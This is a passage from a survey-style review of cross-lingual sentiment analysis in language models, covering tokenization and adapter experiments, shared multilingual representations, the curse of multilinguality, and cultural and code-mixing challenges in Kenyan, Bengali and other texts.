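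Putri also checked whether over-splitting explains the errors. In Sundanese, Balinese and Buginese, neither the number of pieces per word nor the number of pieces a review shared with its Indonesian version consistently predicted whether XLM-R labelled the review correctly. Across languages there was a mild trend, with lower scores in Buginese and Toba Batak, whose words break into more pieces. But Putri concludes that prior exposure to a language matters more than either measure.

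This test could easily miss a real effect. An average over a whole review doesn't show whether the tokenizer split the one word that carries the sentiment. In Buginese, XLM-R was close to guessing, so whether it got a particular review right was mostly luck, and nothing would predict it well.

Another of Putri's experiments provides a stronger argument against tokenization as the main cause. Putri kept XLM-R's tokenizer unchanged and trained small add-on modules, called adapters, on the Wikipedia of each local language that had a large enough one. This training used no sentiment labels. The table compares each language's own adapter with an Indonesian one to control for the effect of adding any module.

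| Language | Indonesian adapter | Own adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Banjarese | 74 | 85 |
| Minangkabau | 75 | 83 |
| Acehnese | 60 | 68 |
| Sundanese | 75 | 82 |
| Javanese | 80 | 85 |
| Buginese | 31 | 18 |
| Balinese | 67 | 46 |

In five of the seven languages, more text raised the score by 5 to 11 points even though the tokenizer split the reviews exactly as before. In Buginese, the adapter left the model with the same score it would get by giving every review the same label, which Putri attributes to the small size of the Buginese Wikipedia. The score fell in Balinese, which is harder to explain.

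XLM-R is a small model from 2019, and much larger models have been trained on more text in these languages. The adapters show that extra text can help without a new tokenizer, but a better tokenizer might help too. A later section covers attempts to extend a tokenizer.

### When less text goes with better scores

In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) found that models often do better in another language than in English, even though English has the most web text. They used an existing English test of 40 short scenarios about who did what to whom, each followed by a yes/no question. In one, John deceives Mary, Lucy "was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. Linguists translated the items into their native languages, 11 in all, and 40 native speakers of each of the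 12 languages answered the same questions. The table shows the share of correct answers, next to Han and colleagues' estimate of each language's share of web text.

| Language | Share of web text | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.6% | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| German | 5.2% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Japanese | 4.7% | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
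| Spanish | 4.1% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Italian | 2.3% | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Turkish | 1.0% | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Greek | 0.7% | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o also did better in Catalan (0.92) than in English, although Catalan has far less text. Japanese has more web text than Spanish, but the models' Japanese answers were little better than chance.

Moskvina and colleagues suggest that tokenization may suit some languages better than others. Token counts don't support this for GPT-4o, whose tokenizer needs slightly more tokens for the Spanish and Italian greetings than for the English one. The tokenizer may still split Spanish text in more useful places, but nobody has shown this.

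They also found that the number of speakers mattered much more for languages with non-Latin scripts. That would fit the idea that a model needs more text to learn a script that shares few pieces with English. But only five of the 12 languages use a non-Latin script, and Japanese and Greek probably account for much of the result.

The test is narrow because all 40 items join two statements with "and". A model that handles this construction badly in English therefore loses points throughout. Translation also changed some items. For example, the Russian version uses "was saved" where the English has "was helped", because the Russian verb for helping has no passive form. Answers such as "unclear" counted as wrong, which penalises a model that is more cautious in one language than in another.

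The Romance languages' lead also doesn't appear in the sentiment results. GPT-4 did worse on the MultiEmo reviews in all four Romance languages than in English, and French had the lowest extraction scores. So the amount of training text predicts scores poorly among well-covered languages.

### German and Chinese in MuBench

Han and colleagues had GPT-4o translate a dozen well-known English tests into the other languages of MuBench, then compared each model's average score in a language with its score in English. GPT-4o's scores dropped noticeably in Tagalog and Burmese, as one would expect, but also in German and Chinese, which are among the languages with the most web text.

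Flaws in the test may explain part of the Chinese drop. On a sample of 100 questions, people rated the Chinese translation 3.85 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning, compared with 4.31 for an existing human translation. Chinese annotators also disagreed with GPT-4o on about 16% of the questions it had judged culturally neutral. Neither problem applies to German, where the translations scored 4.95 and annotators disagreed on only 2% of such questions. The German drop remains unexplained. None of these tests measures sentiment analysis.

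Larger models didn't reliably close the gaps either. Between the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the average gap with English fell from 37 to 29 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but grew from 15 to 19 points on WinoGrande, a test of identifying what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Han and colleagues conclude that the gap begins to close only when a model is near its ceiling in English. One possible reason is that languages compete for a model's limited capacity.

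They also tested the effect of text quantity directly by training small models of 1.2 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of Chinese and English. When each language supplied half the tokens, the model still did better in English. Quantity can't explain that gap, so the cause may be the quality of the Chinese web pages or the translated tests. When English supplied 90% of the tokens, replacing 10 billion of the 500 billion with parallel data (English text paired with its Chinese translation) brought Chinese up to the level of a model trained on 250 billion Chinese tokens.

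## How ability learned in one language carries over to another

Parallel text probably improved Han and colleagues' small model so much in Chinese because it helped the model apply what it had learned from English. Some transfer happens without parallel text. A model can judge the sentiment of French reviews well even if nearly all the labelled reviews in its training were English. The usual explanation is that a model gives texts with similar meanings similar internal representations, so the way it learned to classify sentiment, mostly from English, also works in French.

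### From a French review to a label

Suppose an English prompt asks for the sentiment of "Le service était affreux" ("the service was awful"). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often 32 to 80 of them. Each layer updates every vector using the vectors of the earlier tokens. The vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. The review goes through roughly three stages:

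1. **Reading.** The early layers join pieces of words such as "aff" and "reux" and work out what the words mean in this sentence.
2. **Shared processing.** In the middle layers the hidden state depends more on the meaning and less on the language, so the French sentence and its English translation get similar vectors.
3. **Output.** The last layers turn the result into a token in the required language, here the English word "negative".

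A simple classifier trained on English reviews can give a review and its French translation the same label even if their hidden states are only similar. The classifier computes a score s = w · h + b, where h is the hidden state and the weights w and constant b are learned from the English reviews. It labels a review positive if s is above zero. If the French translation has the hidden state h + d, its score is s + w · d, so the label changes only if adding w · d moves the score across zero. The two hidden states can therefore be quite different, as long as they differ mostly in directions that have little effect on the score.

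According to *CLaS-Bench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states differ enough between languages that a simple classifier can identify a text's language from them with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards.

If w · d is about the same for every French review, the classifier behaves as if its threshold were wrong. It might call too many French reviews negative, for example, and a few labelled French reviews would be enough to correct this. If w · d varies a lot from review to review, a few examples won't help much. Roughly the same reasoning applies to models that write their answers, because they also multiply the last hidden state by a set of weights to choose a token.

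### Is the shared stage English?

Early evidence on the middle layers came from Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) used the logit lens, a method that applies the model's last step to an earlier layer to see which word it would produce there. When Llama 2 translated French words into Chinese, such as "fleur" into 花, the lens showed no sensible answer in the first half of the layers. Then the probability of the English word "flower" rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. Wendler and colleagues think Llama 2 works with abstract concepts whose vectors lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, and they don't conclude that it translates everything into English first.

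*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) extended this to ordinary sentences and other models. The hidden states of 5,260 English sentences were closer to those of their Chinese translations than to those of unrelated Chinese sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. When Llama 3 read Chinese Wikipedia text, the logit lens favoured the English version of the next word over the Chinese one from about layer 17 until layer 31.

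But in Baichuan 2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, the middle layers were closer to Chinese even when the text was English. BLOOM, which had a more balanced training mix, showed no dominant language in the middle layers, yet its hidden states for a text and its translation were still similar. So the English-like middle layers seem to reflect the training mix, and a model can share representations between languages without them.

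Anthropic studied individual features, patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, in its 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku and published the details on its Transformer Circuits Thread. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the shared part of the computation, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 had a substantial influence on the answer in all three.

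The researchers then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model now gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. This is stronger evidence than similar vectors, because it shows the model uses the shared features. However, they had to amplify the new features to about four times their normal strength before the answer changed, so they had probably found only part of the mechanism.

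The researchers also measured how many features were active both in a paragraph and in its translation. The overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, and the difference between the models was largest for languages with different alphabets, such as English and Chinese. English still has an advantage at the output, since the shared features for "large" tend to promote the English word directly but promote the French and Chinese words through additional language-specific features.

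More recent work suggests that the logit lens exaggerates the role of English. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several methods to the same hidden states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. The logit lens assigned much more probability to English than did a method that checks which language's cluster of vectors a hidden state falls in. The two methods disagreed most for models such as Llama 3.1. They were closer for Apertus, the most multilingual model tested, where both found little English. Whether a model appears to "think in English" therefore depends on the model and the method.

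### Does the tone come through?

For sentiment analysis, whether the middle layers preserve the tone of the text matters more than which language they resemble. Wu and colleagues tested this by taking the difference between Llama 3's hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" and adding it to a middle layer while the model continued Spanish tweets and Chinese product reviews. The English pair changed the tone of the continuations about as well as "Bueno" and "Malo" or their Chinese equivalents did. The experiment measured the tone of the model's own writing, which isn't quite the same as its judgement of someone else's text.

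*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) describes a similar test, in which vectors made from English text steered models towards a topic better than vectors made from text in the output language. If the shared space were neutral between languages, the language used to make the vectors shouldn't have mattered.

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, examined how models represent emotions in human-written texts, including English Reddit comments, German plays and Hindi short stories. For each emotion, they compared the average hidden state with a reference direction derived from artificial sentences. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1, the average similarity was 0.93 for English datasets and 0.94 for datasets in five other languages, where 1 would mean identical directions. The largest difference between the two groups in any model was 0.05, with English higher.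 But simple classifiers that used these hidden states named the right emotion less than half the time in both groups, so similar averages don't guarantee good judgements of individual texts.

Toxicity detection, which identifies insulting or hateful language, is similar enough to sentiment analysis to be a useful check. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) found that classifiers trained only on English examples, using a language model's internal features, did moderately worse in Chinese, French, Spanish and Russian than classifiers trained in each language, so only part of the signal is shared across languages.

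All these studies use languages with plenty of digital text, so they can't show whether a model's middle layers represent a writer's tone in Yoruba or Buginese. A model might extract the facts from a Yoruba review and miss the irony, but this is an inference.

### When the text is poorly read

The evidence of trouble at the reading stage is better, although little of it concerns sentiment. In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, Meyer and Buys (2026) passed sentences in 30 languages through nine open models and measured the similarity between the vectors of random pairs of tokens. If all the vectors in a language point in nearly the same direction, a model has difficulty telling words apart.

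In Llama 3.1 8B, the less web text a language had, the more similar its vectors were to one another. The rank correlation between the two was −0.52 at the input and −0.93 a quarter of the way through the model (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). In the Gemma 3 models the pattern was weaker and sometimes reversed. Amharic was an exception, probably because none of the other languages uses its script.

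Meyer and Buys also tried to reduce the crowding by training the models further on text in ten African languages, with a penalty for crowded vectors. The penalty spread the vectors out, but on tests of knowledge, inference and mathematics it raised the larger models' scores only slightly more than ordinary further training did. Crowding is therefore probably more a result of scarce training text than the main cause of errors.

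*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports a hint that sentiment ability carries over between languages. When a small, mostly English model processed a French passage from *Harry Potter*, its middle layers tracked the sentiment plausibly, but its first layers didn't, probably because the tokenizer had split the French words badly. XLM-R's near-chance accuracy on Buginese reviews also seems to come from trouble processing the input, since its training text contained no Buginese, but Putri tested only the model's output labels, not its internal processing stages.

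Ability seems to carry over better between similar languages. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) finds that models reuse the same grammatical mechanisms across 15 languages, and more so when the languages have similar structure.

### When the output is the problem

A model may also understand a text and still give the wrong label. The best evidence comes from emotion detection, in which a model chooses from labels such as joy, anger and fear. In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen3 8B with five labelled examples at a time and averaged the activity of each of the 20 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to following such examples. They added these averages into a "function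 vector" and inserted it into the model while it labelled new texts with no examples in the prompt. The table gives macro-F1.

| Language of the texts | No vector | Vector from English examples | Vector from examples in the same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| German | 16.9 | 44.1 | 41.9 |
| Chinese | 18.4 | 44.2 | 43.5 |
| Spanish | 41.4 | 62.4 | 62.8 |
| Russian | 52.5 | 72.1 | 74.5 |

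The English vector raised the German score by 27 points, slightly more than a German vector did. English's lead over German also fell by about half, from 19.5 to 9.6 points. Because the English vector can't have added any knowledge of German, Qwen3 must already have extracted much of the emotional content of the German texts without using it properly.

Some of this gain probably comes from formatting. Xue and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer, so a model that began with "The emotion is" got no credit, and the vector may mostly have made it start with a label. That would still be an output failure, but a user could fix it with a better prompt or a less strict scoring script. The vector could also have helped the model identify the task, so the experiment doesn't prove that everything before the last layers worked.

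Another way to look for hidden knowledge is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads the hidden states, and check whether it beats the model's own answers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that when models wrote free-form answers, a simple baseline using ten features of the visible text did as well as the probes or better. A good probe score therefore doesn't prove that a model has hidden knowledge that a review is negative.

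*The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) describes a different output failure. When models translated single words, the right concept often appeared in the middle layers as a word in some well-resourced language, but the models then failed to produce the word in a low-resource target language. This should matter little for whole-text labelling with English labels, because the model doesn't have to write in the language of the review. It probably explains little of the opinion extraction gap either, since the model can copy the opinion target from the text.

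### A test with customer calls

*The Model Arena for Cross-lingual Sentiment Analysis* (Zhu, Gardiner and colleagues, 2024) measures how much sentiment ability transfers from English to Spanish, French and Chinese. The researchers used transcripts of customer calls from Dialpad, their employer. They fine-tuned ten public models on 30,000 English utterances labelled positive, negative or neutral, then tested them on 3,000 utterances in each of the other languages. They also repeated the training with 60 labelled examples in the test language added. They couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 on private data, so they put 300 English examples in its prompt, and later added 60 in the test language.

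Each cell gives two micro-F1 scores, the first with English examples only and the second with the extra 60. The three labels were equally common, so guessing would score about 33.

| Model | Spanish | French | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 47.1 / 71.0 | 45.3 / 69.3 | 54.2 / 73.7 | 48.9 / 71.3 |
| XLM-R large | 58.7 / 67.1 | 76.8 / 82.7 | 76.9 / 81.7 | 70.8 / 77.2 |
| mT5 large | 63.4 / 65.3 | 79.7 / 83.7 | 77.3 / 80.8 | 73.5 / 76.6 |
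| Llama 3 8B | 57.9 / 77.6 | 77.4 / 85.2 | 73.3 / 83.5 | 69.5 / 82.1 |
| GPT-4 (prompted) | 74.8 / 76.8 | 79.3 / 80.3 | 80.2 / 80.4 | 78.1 / 79.2 |

After training on English alone, XLM-R beat Llama 3 by only 1.3 points, and Llama 3, which has about 14 times as many parameters, was ahead in French. mT5 had a more convincing lead over Llama 3. With 60 extra examples, Llama 3 beat XLM-R, mT5 and GPT-4. Fine-tuning made the difference, since adding the same number of examples to GPT-4's prompt raised its average by only about one point.

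Including just sixty utterances, 0.2% of the training data, raised mBERT's average by 22 points and Llama 3's by 13. That is far too few to teach a model Spanish or Chinese. The gains would be expected if the hidden states already contained most of the necessary information, but the English training had put the boundaries between labels in the wrong place for the other languages. This evidence is indirect because Zhu and colleagues didn't look inside the models.

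Ten of the twelve models tested, including GPT-4, did worst in Spanish, although Chinese is much further from English. The Spanish utterances came from real calls, whereas GPT-4 had translated the French and Chinese ones from English calls. The French and Chinese scores therefore measure transfer between languages with the content held constant, while the Spanish score also reflects differences in what callers talk about and how they complain. The Spanish score is more realistic for a company with foreign-language customers.

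### The curse of multilinguality

All languages in a model share the same parameters, so learning one can also reduce performance in others. The developers of XLM-R named this the "curse of multilinguality" in 2020. As a model of fixed size learns more languages, its performance first improves, especially in low-resource languages, but declines beyond some number of languages.

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, argue that the number of languages isn't the main problem. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, always 40% English, and increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400. They divided the remaining 60% among those languages in two ways. The "natural" mix follows the amount of text available in each language. Temperature sampling raises each language's share to the power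 of 1/3.3 and rescales the results, so a language with 1,000 times as much text as another gets only about 8 times as many tokens. Pages in small languages therefore appear far more often in training than under the natural mix.

The table gives the results in English. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Other languages | Loss, natural mix | Loss, temperature sampling | Benchmarks, natural mix | Benchmarks, temperature sampling |
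|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 50.1% | 43.2% |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 49.3% | 43.8% |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 49.6% | 42.1% |

With the natural mix, adding languages made no difference. With temperature sampling, the English loss rose slightly and the loss in other languages rose by up to about 0.1, so the model gave the correct next token up to roughly 10% less probability. Foroutan and colleagues attribute these increases to the models' limited capacity and to the poor quality of text in very small languages, which temperature sampling repeats many times.

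The experiment supports the second explanation only indirectly, because it did not compare clean and noisy text in the same languages. Temperature sampling also takes tokens away from the larger languages, and the loss rose less when the amount of text in the original languages stayed constant. The natural mix is a weak test of the curse, since the 375 added languages have so little text that they hardly change the training data.

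Other experiments give clearer evidence that limited model capacity lowers scores when languages are added. Pixel language models read pictures of text and have no tokenizer, so adding languages can't reduce the share of a vocabulary available to each one. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) kept the amount of text per language fixed and found that adding languages still lowered scores on all five benchmarks. A larger model recovered the losses and did better than the model trained on only four languages.

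*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) examines rewriting informal spellings in standard form. Performance was best with two or three languages and fell by about 40% with twelve, even though the total training data grew with each added language. When the total was fixed, performance fell by 52%.

The curse of multilinguality may not be inevitable. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity needed to keep representations aligned across languages grows only logarithmically with the number of languages, so going from 10 to 100 languages adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The proof shows that this alignment is possible, but training may not achieve it. *ATLAS* (2025), which fits equations to the results of many training runs, estimates that the curse is mild and that positive transfer between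 languages partly offsets it.

Foroutan and colleagues also tested whether adding English training text hurts a model's performance in other languages. They kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English until it made up 60% of the total, and performance in the other languages did not drop. In a model trained on Slavic languages, English helped the smaller ones about as much as Russian did, as long as the helper language made up no more than half of the text. Above half, Russian was slightly better when the smaller languages had very little text of their own. Using English and Russian together worked best.

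None of these studies measured the curse on sentiment across languages. The extraction results are consistent with it, since the small models' scores fell by a much larger percentage from Russian to Tatar than the large models' scores did. But the models were also trained on different text, so capacity may explain only part of that difference.

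## Culture, register, dialect and mixed languages

Research on cross-lingual transfer usually assumes that a text and its translation should get the same label. This is nearly always true for facts but sometimes false for attitudes, because people express approval, anger or contempt partly through local conventions that a literal translation drops. A model that gives a sentence and its literal translation nearly the same hidden state will also give them the same label, so better transfer can't correct this kind of error and may cause it.

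### Attitude that depends on convention

One member of a Kenyan WhatsApp group wrote "Kama hauko shule shindaapo", which means "If you are not in school, stay there". The translation is accurate but reads like advice. *Beyond Metrics* (Ochieng, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) explains that the original is a put-down, because it suggests that someone who isn't in school shouldn't join the discussion.

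*Reasoning Beyond Labels* (Ochieng, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) gives more examples from the same source. "Sawa tu" means "just okay", but it can signal resignation or frustration, depending on the tone and the emoji that follows. Religious phrases are also hard to label. For "U can't see the future but God can", one Kenyan annotator chose neutral because they saw no strong emotion, while the other chose positive because they saw trust in God and reassurance. The message is in English, so knowing more Swahili wouldn't help a model label it.

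Politeness can disappear in translation because some languages mark it in their grammar and others don't. *Language Unalignability* (2026) argues that no mapping can preserve honorifics (word forms that show respect) in a language that has no equivalent. For example, a Korean customer may show anger by dropping the polite verb endings, while the English translation of the complaint stays the same.

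Other difficulties come from vocabulary. The Chinese word 好 usually means "good", but in 好烦 ("very annoying") it only strengthens the complaint. *Cultural Bias Matters* (2025) uses this example to explain some of a model's sentiment errors. More Chinese training text should fix such errors, but understanding the Kenyan put-down also requires some knowledge of how Kenyans regard schooling.

Figurative language seems harder for large language models than other cultural content. In *Be My Cheese?* (Van Doren, Ford and colleagues, 2026), seven models translated English marketing emails into 15 languages, and five native speakers per language rated the results from 0 to 3. Holiday references averaged 2.20 and cultural concepts such as "zero-waste" 2.19, but idioms averaged 1.65 and puns 1.45. The models often translated the pun "will you brie mine?" as "be my cheese". The experiment included just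 four idioms and four puns. It also tested translation from English, so it is only indirect evidence of how well models interpret idioms in other languages.

These conventions also weaken the tests. *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (2023) criticizes the practice of copying emotion labels from a text to its translation, because it assumes that people everywhere experience emotion identically. Even a perfect translation may need a different label. In *Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation*, Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues found that modern language models also change which label fits a text when they translate it, and they suspect that cultural differences are a cause.

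### Messages from two Nairobi chat groups

Both studies by Ochieng and colleagues use messages from two WhatsApp groups for young people living with HIV in Nairobi's informal settlements. The researchers wanted to flag negative messages to help the medical facilitator who moderated the groups. Members wrote mostly in English, but also in Swahili and Sheng, a city slang that blends Swahili, English and local languages. They often mixed languages within a single message (code-mixing).

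The 2024 study gave 3,719 messages to seven instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Each model had to label each message as positive, negative or neutral and explain its choice. Mistral 7B, one of the smallest, got the highest weighted F1, slightly ahead of GPT-4.

This ranking is a poor measure of how well the models understood the messages, because 94% of the messages were neutral. A program that labelled every message neutral would have a weighted F1 of 0.91. Mistral 7B was the best at neutral messages, while GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were the best at the rare negative ones, which matter most to the facilitator.

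Understanding those negative messages also depended most on knowing the local languages. About 80% of the 137 negative messages contained some Swahili or Sheng, while most of the 80 positive ones were in English. Of the messages entirely in Swahili, 11% were negative, compared with 2% of those entirely in English. A model that relies on the English words would therefore mainly miss negative messages.

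Ochieng and colleagues then examined the models' explanations for 261 messages. All seven models correctly labelled "Hi guys meeting yetu imekuewaje" ("Hey guys how was the meeting") as neutral, but only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo interpreted it correctly. Llama 2 translated the last word as "it's okay", and Mixtral, another Mistral model, translated it as "has been organized".

The put-down about school produced the opposite pattern. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo translated it correctly but classified it as neutral advice. Llama 2 and Gemma 7B chose the right label, negative, for the wrong reasons. Llama 2's explanation was that the writer was sad because the school was closed, and Gemma's was that someone wouldn't be able to attend school that day. A score based on labels would therefore rank the two models that misread this message above the two that translated it correctly.

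A model's explanation may not reflect how it produced its label, but if the explanation mistranslates the sentence, the model probably interpreted the sentence poorly. Such a model may be good enough for sorting messages, but using it to summarize or answer them would be risky.

The models made errors in English as well as in Swahili and Sheng. One English chain message told readers to send it to everyone they love and said they were lovable if they got five back. All seven models classified it as positive, but the annotators labelled it neutral, presumably because it was an instruction to forward a message.

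Two Kenyans aged 20 to 24 labelled 6,197 messages from the groups for the 2025 study. They disagreed on only 76 (1.2%), so messages like the one about God are rare. However, the researchers had refined the instructions through pilot tests and discussion, which probably raised agreement. Annotators can also agree on a label that depends entirely on local knowledge.

About a quarter of the messages in this version were positive or negative and the rest were neutral, probably partly because it kept very short messages. Labelling every message neutral would therefore give a weighted F1 of only about 0.64. With labelled examples in the prompt, GPT-4 and Mistral 7B scored 0.90 and Gemma 3 27B scored 0.89, so these models extracted a lot of information from the messages. However, human raters gave Mistral 7B the lowest marks for its explanations.

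Ochieng and colleagues also had GPT-4 rewrite the positive and negative messages with the opposite sentiment. For example, "Napenda wazo lako" ("I like your idea") became "Sipendi wazo lako" ("I dislike your idea"). They multiplied each model's F1 by its coverage, the share of messages for which it returned a valid label. On this combined measure, Gemma 3 fell from 0.94 to 0.47 and Mistral 7B from 0.89 to 0.47, and they concluded that open models are fragile when sentiment changes. Dividing the combined score by coverage recovers the F1 alone, which shows a different pattern.

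| Model | Coverage of rewritten messages | Combined score | F1 on the messages it labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Phi-4 | 99.5% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.6% | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 47.4% | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.6% | 0.35 | 0.93 |

When Gemma 3 and Mistral 7B returned a label, it was almost always correct. Three models labelled nearly the same share of the messages, which suggests a technical fault, such as a formatting problem, more than confusion about tone. The test also favours GPT-4, which wrote the messages. Human raters found only about two thirds of the messages natural, and GPT-4 often replaced slang with standard Swahili or English.

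### When a sentence and its translation get opposite labels

A wrong label is most damaging when it reverses the sentiment. Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment*, measured how often this happens between Bengali and English, using 7,350 Bengali sentences with English translations. They tested four small encoder models already trained to classify sentiment, but no instruction-tuned models.

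Each model labelled both versions of a sentence. Lia and Roy Dipta converted each label into a score from −1 to 1, where the sign gives the polarity and the size reflects the model's confidence. Neutral labels scored 0. A pair counted as a polarity inversion if one version scored above 0.1 and the other below −0.1, and the inversion rate is the share of pairs that met this condition.

The table also gives the average distance (from 0 to 2) between the two scores for formal and colloquial Bengali. Formal Bengali, called Sadhu, is a literary register with many Sanskrit-derived words and old verb forms. Colloquial Bengali, called Cholito, is the modern standard.

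| Model | Inversions | Inversion rate | Distance, formal | Distance, colloquial | Penalty on formal Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-T | 267 | 3.6% | 0.286 | 0.266 | 8% |
| Tabularis | 635 | 8.6% | 0.239 | 0.161 | 48% |
| IndicBERT | 1,471 | 20.0% | 0.459 | 0.292 | 57% |
| mDistilBERT | 2,107 | 28.7% | 0.456 | 0.379 | 20% |

mDistilBERT scored "This is a complete disaster and I hate it" at −0.98 and its Bengali translation at +0.53. No reader of Bengali would call that sentence positive. In most cases, however, the audit can't show which label is wrong, because nobody labelled the sentences by hand. It compares two outputs of the same model.

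The inversion rate still puts an upper limit on accuracy, because at least one label in every inverted pair must be wrong if the translations preserve the sentiment. mDistilBERT's accuracy, averaged over the two languages, therefore can't exceed about 86%. A low inversion rate doesn't show that a model is accurate, since a program that labeled every sentence positive would have a rate of zero.

Some inversions are also weak evidence of how well a model understands a language. IndicBERT scored "In football this is called the killer ball or the final ball" at +0.67 in English and −0.81 in Bengali. The sentence expresses no sentiment, so neither label is right. A classifier with no neutral option has to label such sentences positive or negative, and a small change in wording can flip the label. This would inflate its inversion rate compared with a classifier that can answer "neutral".

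Lia and Roy Dipta attribute mDistilBERT's inversions to compression, the shrinking of a larger model. But Tabularis is a compressed model of the same type, with additional training on synthetic text in many languages, and its inversion rate is less than a third of mDistilBERT's. IndicBERT specializes in Indian languages but does much worse than XLM-T, which was trained on large amounts of multilingual social media text. The kind of sentiment training a model gets therefore seems to matter at least as much as its size or regional focus.

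All four models diverge more on formal Bengali, probably because most training text comes from web pages and social media, which are mainly colloquial. Results are therefore likely to be less consistent for Bengali literature and older official documents. Some of the extra divergence may come from differences in content between the formal and colloquial sentences. The audit doesn't cover regional dialects.

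### Does cultural distance predict worse transfer?

Bengali differs from English in both culture and amount of training text, so we can't tell from a poor result in Bengali which difference caused it. Liu, Yang and Wang (2026) tried to separate the two effects statistically in *An Experimental Study on the Influence of Culture on Cross-Lingual Sentiment Transfer*. They tested seven small multilingual models (usually encoder models like XLM-R) on five languages in over 300 runs. Transfer was worse between culturally distant languages, and cultural distance remained a significant predictor after they controlled for other factors.

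They used a linear mixed-effects regression, a method for data in which many results come from the same few models. In a simple version, the predicted score of a run is

score = a + u + b₁ × cultural distance + b₂ × training text + b₃ × linguistic distance

Here a is the overall average, and u is a separate adjustment for each model, so that a strong model doesn't distort the comparison between languages. The coefficient b₁ is how much the score changes with cultural distance when training text and linguistic distance stay the same. Cultural distance has an "independent" effect if b₁ stays negative with the other terms in the equation. The regression can control only for factors that researchers measure and include.

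The result also depends on how researchers measure cultural distance. One common method compares countries' answers to surveys of values, which works poorly for languages such as Spanish or Arabic that people speak in many countries. *Cross-Cultural Similarity Features for Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning of Pragmatically Motivated Tasks* (2020) instead used linguistic signs of culture, including how much speakers leave to context. This measure helped researchers choose which languages to transfer from for sentiment analysis, but not for parsing, the analysis of grammatical structure. That suggests it captures more than general similarity between languages, which should have helped with both tasks.

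Five languages are very few for separating the effect of culture from that of resources. They form only ten pairs, and repeating the experiments with more models or settings doesn't add any. If the culturally distant languages are also the ones with less text, the regression can't easily separate the two effects. For example, a correlation of 0.9 between cultural distance and resources makes the margin of error on b₁ about 2.3 times as wide as it would be with no correlation. Languages such as Japanese, which has plenty of text but is culturally far from English, and Irish, which has little text but is culturally close, would help most.

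Each language may also have its own dataset, with its own topics and annotators, and the inconsistent Spanish tweets described earlier show how much this can matter. Liu and colleagues call cultural misalignment the "principal structural bottleneck" for small models. Their result supports culture as one cause, but ten language pairs are too few to establish that it is the main one.

They also found that the models' internal representations encode cultural distinctions, but the models fail to turn these into the right labels in "high-context" cultures, where speakers leave much unsaid. If so, a modest number of labelled examples from the target culture might help more than a lot of extra text.

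Evidence from related tasks points more towards language than culture. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) found that linguistic similarity was the strongest measurable predictor of transfer in hate-speech detection, with a correlation of 0.46, while the difference in dataset size mattered little. But similar languages often belong to similar cultures, so this doesn't rule out culture.

*Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media* (2026) trained classifiers on English posts about a financial asset and tested them on posts in other languages about the same asset on the same platform. Classifiers that saw only words lost the most accuracy, over 25% in some cases, and those that saw only emojis lost the least. Emoji habits also vary between cultures, so the emoji classifiers should have lost more if culture were the main obstacle here.

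### The same event, different feelings

Some writers describe an event without saying how they felt, as in the restaurant review about staff who made a drink that wasn't on the list. To label such a text, a model needs information about how people where the event happened would react to it.

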